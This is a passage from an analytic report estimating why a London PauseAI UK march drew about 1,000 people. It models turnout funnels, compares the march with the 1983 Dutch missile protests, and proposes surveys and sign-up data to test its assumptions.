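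The number of sympathizers doesn't affect the estimated crowd, because doubling that number would halve the share of sympathizers who received a request. A crowd of 1,000 is therefore equally compatible with 3 million sympathizers and with 21 million.

### What share of sympathizers marched

The turnout rate depends heavily on who counts as having stayed away. The rates in the table are based on an assumed crowd of 1,000, so a crowd of 500 would double every number after "1 in".

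| Base | If 12% sympathize | If 60% sympathize |
|---|---|---|
| About 7 million adult Londoners | 1 in 860 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 54 million UK adults | 1 in 6,600 | 1 in 32,000 |

The 12% is the middle estimate of the share of people who want a pause and accept protest. The 60% is the share who favored a global ban on smarter-than-human AI in YouGov's 2023 poll for ControlAI, which *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023) reported.

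Neither base is quite right, because counting only Londoners leaves out marchers who traveled, while counting all UK adults assumes that someone in Aberdeen could attend as easily as someone in London. Suppose 700 of the marchers lived in London and 300 didn't. If 60% of adults sympathized everywhere, one London sympathizer in 6,000 would have marched, compared with one in 94,000 elsewhere in the UK. Rates must also have varied within London, since CiudadCCS reported that most of the marchers were young.

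The 60% column is the fairer comparison with the Dutch demonstration of 1983, because the Dutch figure also counts everyone who shared the movement's opinion, whether or not they approved of marching. About one in 18 Dutch opponents of cruise missiles went to The Hague. Dutch opponents were roughly 230 times as likely to march as sympathizers of an AI pause in London, and 1,800 times as likely as sympathizers across Britain.

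Public opinion can't explain a difference of that size. In the same 2023 poll, 74% of Britons thought it crucial to prevent AI from exceeding human capabilities. The same share of Klandermans and Oegema's Dutch sample opposed the missiles. The questions differ, and few Britons had thought about superhuman AI as hard as the Dutch had thought about missiles. Still, the crowds differed about 2,000-fold as a share of the population, even though the majorities were the same size.

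The Dutch case is a very demanding benchmark, however. It was a national demonstration at the height of a campaign with local groups around the country, and people could reach The Hague from almost anywhere in the Netherlands within a few hours. The Dutch government also faced a definite decision that it could make itself, whereas PauseAI UK wants an international treaty, which the British government can propose but can't bring about alone. Researchers choose to study demonstrations like the one in The Hague partly because they are so large, so an ordinary march will nearly always look like a failure by comparison.

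A less demanding benchmark is the share of Europeans who attend any demonstration in a year, which Klandermans puts at 6% to 7%. The British rate may be a little lower. In the survey by Mercea and colleagues, 12% had protested within three years, which implies at least 4% a year.

At a rate of 6.5%, about 3.5 million British adults demonstrate each year. If a quarter of them want an AI pause, the same share as in the middle estimate for all adults, then about 880,000 people want a pause and attend a demonstration on some issue each year. The November march drew at most one in 880 of them.

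This comparison is still harsh in one respect, because it sets a single afternoon against a year of demonstrations on every subject. But those 880,000 people don't object to marching and can evidently find time for it, so they either didn't hear about this march or didn't care enough about a pause to go.

### The step with the largest loss

In absolute numbers, most people drop out at the start, because about 47 million adults are not sympathizers. The share of people who get through each step is a better guide to what limits turnout. In the table, "1 in 120" means one person in 120 got through the step, so the step with the highest second number loses the largest share of people. Every row is consistent with a crowd of 1,000.

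| Assumptions | Sympathize | Receive a request | Decide to go | Come | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle values | 1 in 8 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 37 | 1 in 1.5 | Asking |
| 21 million sympathizers | 1 in 2.6 | 1 in 380 | 1 in 37 | 1 in 1.5 | Asking |
| 3.3 million sympathizers, 105,000 requests | 1 in 16 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 70 | 1 in 1.5 | Motivation |
| Londoners only, receiving half of the 55,000 requests | 1 in 8 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 18 | 1 in 1.5 | Asking |
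| News reports count as requests and reach a fifth of sympathizers | 1 in 8 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 880 | 1 in 1.5 | Motivation |
| Only 60,000 firm sympathizers, half of whom receive a request | 1 in 900 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1.5 | Sympathy |

With the middle values, the largest loss is of sympathizers who are never asked to protest, and it would be larger if there were more sympathizers. With 6.6 million sympathizers, this remains the largest loss unless more than about 100,000 people received a request. PauseAI UK and its supporters alone are unlikely to have asked that many. If ControlAI had also emailed its roughly 50,000 British subscribers, the total would have come close to 100,000, though the two organizations' lists must share many names.

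The conclusion depends on what counts as being asked. If seeing a news report is enough, far more sympathizers got through that step, and the largest loss is at motivation instead. The table's figure of one in five sympathizers reached by news is a guess, but the same would be true if news reached only one in 50. A group deciding whether to spend its money on publicity or on personal invitations therefore needs to know how many sympathizers had heard about the march and stayed home.

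Failure to turn up is never close to the largest loss. With the middle values, only 1,000 of 55,000 people both decide to go and turn up. Even if work, illness or train problems caused all 54,000 absences, more sympathizers would have been lost because nobody asked them to come.

The last row defines sympathizers more narrowly, leaving out people who tell a pollster they want a pause and have nothing against marches but would never go to one for this cause. If nearly everyone in the 6.6 million is like that, the movement has already asked many of its real potential protesters to join, and its main problem is that too few people care.

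### Two explanations for the same crowd

A crowd of 1,000 in Britain could mean that millions of people firmly support a pause but nobody has asked them to protest, or that many people support a pause in polls but few feel strongly about it.

If millions of people sympathize with an AI pause, the 55,000 who were asked to march were much like the rest. About one in 55 of them marched, and the others stayed home for ordinary reasons such as having no one to go with. The remaining 6.5 million would respond similarly if asked.

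If hardly anyone outside a core group would march, whoever asked them, that core might number about 60,000. The Ipsos survey of August 2026 implies that about 270,000 British adults consider AI or technology the country's most important issue, and the core would be a little over a fifth of them. People who care that much go looking for an organization, so perhaps half of the core had already signed up with PauseAI UK or knew someone who had. One in 30 of that half marched.

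Asking ten times as many people would separate the two explanations. If PauseAI UK and its supporters asked 550,000 people instead of 55,000, in the same mix of emails and personal requests, the predicted crowds would be:

| Explanation | Assumption about the new requests | Predicted crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of firm sympathizers | The people who receive them are as willing as those asked before | 10,000 |
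| Millions of firm sympathizers | The people who receive them are a quarter as willing | 3,250 |
| A core of 60,000 | They reach the whole core | 2,000 |
| A core of 60,000 | They go to random people who want a pause and accept protest | About 1,100 |

The second row matters because organizers start with the people who are easiest to persuade. A crowd of 3,250 would be disappointing after ten times the effort, but still too large to be explained by a core of 60,000 unless asking had also made the core bigger. That could happen, as it did with many of Munson's anti-abortion activists, because a lukewarm supporter who comes to one march with a friend may be in the core by the next.

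A group could run a much cheaper test by asking 10,000 people to march who want a pause and accept protest but have no connection to the movement. If there are millions of firm sympathizers, between 45 and 180 of the 10,000 should march. If there is only a core, about 46 of the 10,000 would belong to it, and one or two would march. The group would have to check names at the march, since 45 extra people wouldn't be noticeable in a crowd of 1,000. Finding the 10,000 would also take work, because at the middle estimate only about one in eight adults who answer the door would qualify.

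The surge of September 2026 suddenly made PauseAI UK's list much longer, but it differed from this experiment because the new people came forward by themselves after frightening news, while the experiment has a group approach people who have made no move. The new people should have been keener than the average sympathizer, yet at most one in 20 of them marched. The crowd did grow, from "more than 300" in February (PauseAI's figure for a crowd it shared with Pull the Plug) to between 500 and 1,000 in November. But the news may also have enlarged the core, in which case the crowd would have grown even if nobody had sent an email.

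That evidence makes the prediction of 10,000 look too high. Strangers are unlikely to respond as well as people who signed up because they were alarmed. Support for a pause also falls by about half when a poll offers a slowdown instead, so many of the 6.6 million probably hold the view weakly. But nothing shows that firm sympathizers are as rare as one adult in 900. Naming AI as the most important issue facing Britain is a strict test, since many people march for their third or fourth concern. Asking ten times as many people seems most likely to produce a crowd of 2,000 to 4,000, which would be the largest pause march yet but small for London.

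### The narrow end of the funnel

Someone has to ask volunteers to take part, and PauseAI UK had few people working regularly behind the scenes. In spring 2026, about 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month on this work, not counting time at events, while Miller thought that perhaps 100 reliably took part when prompted.

| | Approximate number | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathizers | 6.6 million | |
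| Received a request | 55,000 | 1 in 120 |
| Marched in November | 1,000 | 1 in 55 |
| Reliably take part when prompted | 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Regularly work behind the scenes | 20 | 1 in 5 |

The last two numbers predate the September surge, so they are probably higher now. If 200 people now take part reliably, one marcher in five is a regular. Either way, the funnel narrows much less after the march than before it. PauseAI UK seems reasonably good at keeping people who have turned up once, though most of them may be people who would stay anyway.

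Twenty volunteers who each work three hours a month provide 60 hours a month. If each personal request took one minute, asking another 495,000 people would take them more than 11 years. Paid staff can do some of the work, but the branch's whole budget was about £100,000 a year. Emails are quick to send, but PauseAI UK has so far gained email addresses mostly when AI was in the news. Most of the extra requests would have to come from marchers asking their friends or from other organizations asking their members.

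Miller hopes for 10,000 dedicated volunteers, who would each give five hours a month, including time at events. Miller put the chance of reaching that number before AI transforms the world at about 20% with the branch's current staff and funding, and about 50% with ten staff. If one marcher in ten were still a reliable volunteer, 10,000 volunteers would mean marches of 100,000. The ratio might not hold at that size, because very large crowds usually contain more people who come only once.

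Klandermans distinguishes between building a new network and co-opting an existing one, such as a church or a union. Co-opting is easier and much faster because the members already know each other and the organization can already reach them. But a network that a movement builds itself is more reliable, and a co-opted one may use the campaign for its own ends. The first-time marcher who complained about speeches against billionaires at the joint march in February had encountered a mild version of that problem.

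A 2026 London march against the far right shows what borrowing other groups' members can achieve. Positive News' *'People want a different vision of society'* reported that the organizer was the Together Alliance, a coalition of more than 500 organizations. Police estimated that nearly 50,000 people marched, or about 100 per organization. PauseAI UK drew up to ten times that average in November as the only organizer. The average is rough, since a coalition that size usually mixes a few very large organizations with many tiny ones. It still suggests that PauseAI UK's turnout is unremarkable for one small group, and that drawing tens of thousands of people usually requires many groups to ask their own members.

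### Data that would replace the guesses

The easiest improvement is to count the crowd properly. The Together Alliance claimed more than half a million marchers, over ten times the police estimate, according to Positive News. Reports of the November pause march differ less, but a crowd count that is off by a factor of two still doubles or halves the calculated rate at which people responded to requests. A march of 1,000 is small enough for two volunteers with clickers to count separately as it passes through a narrow street. If their totals agree to within a few percent, the count is good enough.

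Estimating the early steps requires a two-wave panel survey, in which researchers question the same people before and after a march. A few weeks before the march, they would identify sympathizers by letting people choose between "slow down" and "stop" and asking whether they accept protest. They would also ask whether people had heard about the march, whether anyone had asked them to come, and whether they would go if a friend did. After the march, they would ask whether people went, why not if they didn't, and what they now think should happen to AI.

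Asking the same people the opinion question again would help show whether a pause has millions of firm sympathizers or only a small core. If most of those who chose "stop" choose it again six weeks later, their support is fairly firm. If half of them switch to "slow down" without any major news about AI, the mobilization potential is much smaller than a single poll suggests.

A panel of 10,000 British adults would work well for those questions but badly for the later steps. With the middle values, it would include about 1,200 sympathizers, only about ten of whom would have received a request. It would most likely include no marchers, since only one adult in 54,000 marched. The researchers would need a second sample from the organizers' lists. At an attendance rate of 1% to 2%, a sample of 5,000 names should contain 50 to 100 marchers, enough to compare with the people who stayed home.

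Organizers could use sign-up logs to work out the show-up rate with little effort. PauseAI's registration page for the February march showed 92 people as going at one point, and 227 people eventually signed up. Registration times would show whether the other 135 signed up after an email, after a news story or gradually as friends asked friends. To learn who came, organizers could ask people to check in at the start or reply to a one-question email the next day. Checking in works better because people who stayed home are less likely to answer the email.

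Pull The Plug's form for the march of December 5 collected most of what a researcher would want, including an email address, a postcode and, optionally, an organization. The postcodes would show how many people planned to travel from outside London, so researchers would not have to choose between 7 million Londoners and 54 million British adults as the base. The form did not ask who had invited the person, but one more question could, with answers such as a friend, a relative, a colleague, an organization's email or nobody.

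Sign-up forms miss people who turn up without registering, so interviewers need to ask the same question at the march. They would pick roughly every fifth person along the route, as the European researchers did, to avoid talking only to the friendliest people or those with the best placards. They would ask each marcher who invited them, how many people they invited, how many of those came, whether they registered, and whether they wanted a pause or had come about something else. The answers would show how many new marchers each participant brings.

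About 300 answers from a crowd of 1,000 would give percentages accurate to within 5 points. If only a third of recipients mailed back a questionnaire, as in the European surveys, organizers would have to hand one to 900 of the 1,000 marchers. One-minute interviews on the street would be more practical for a march this small.
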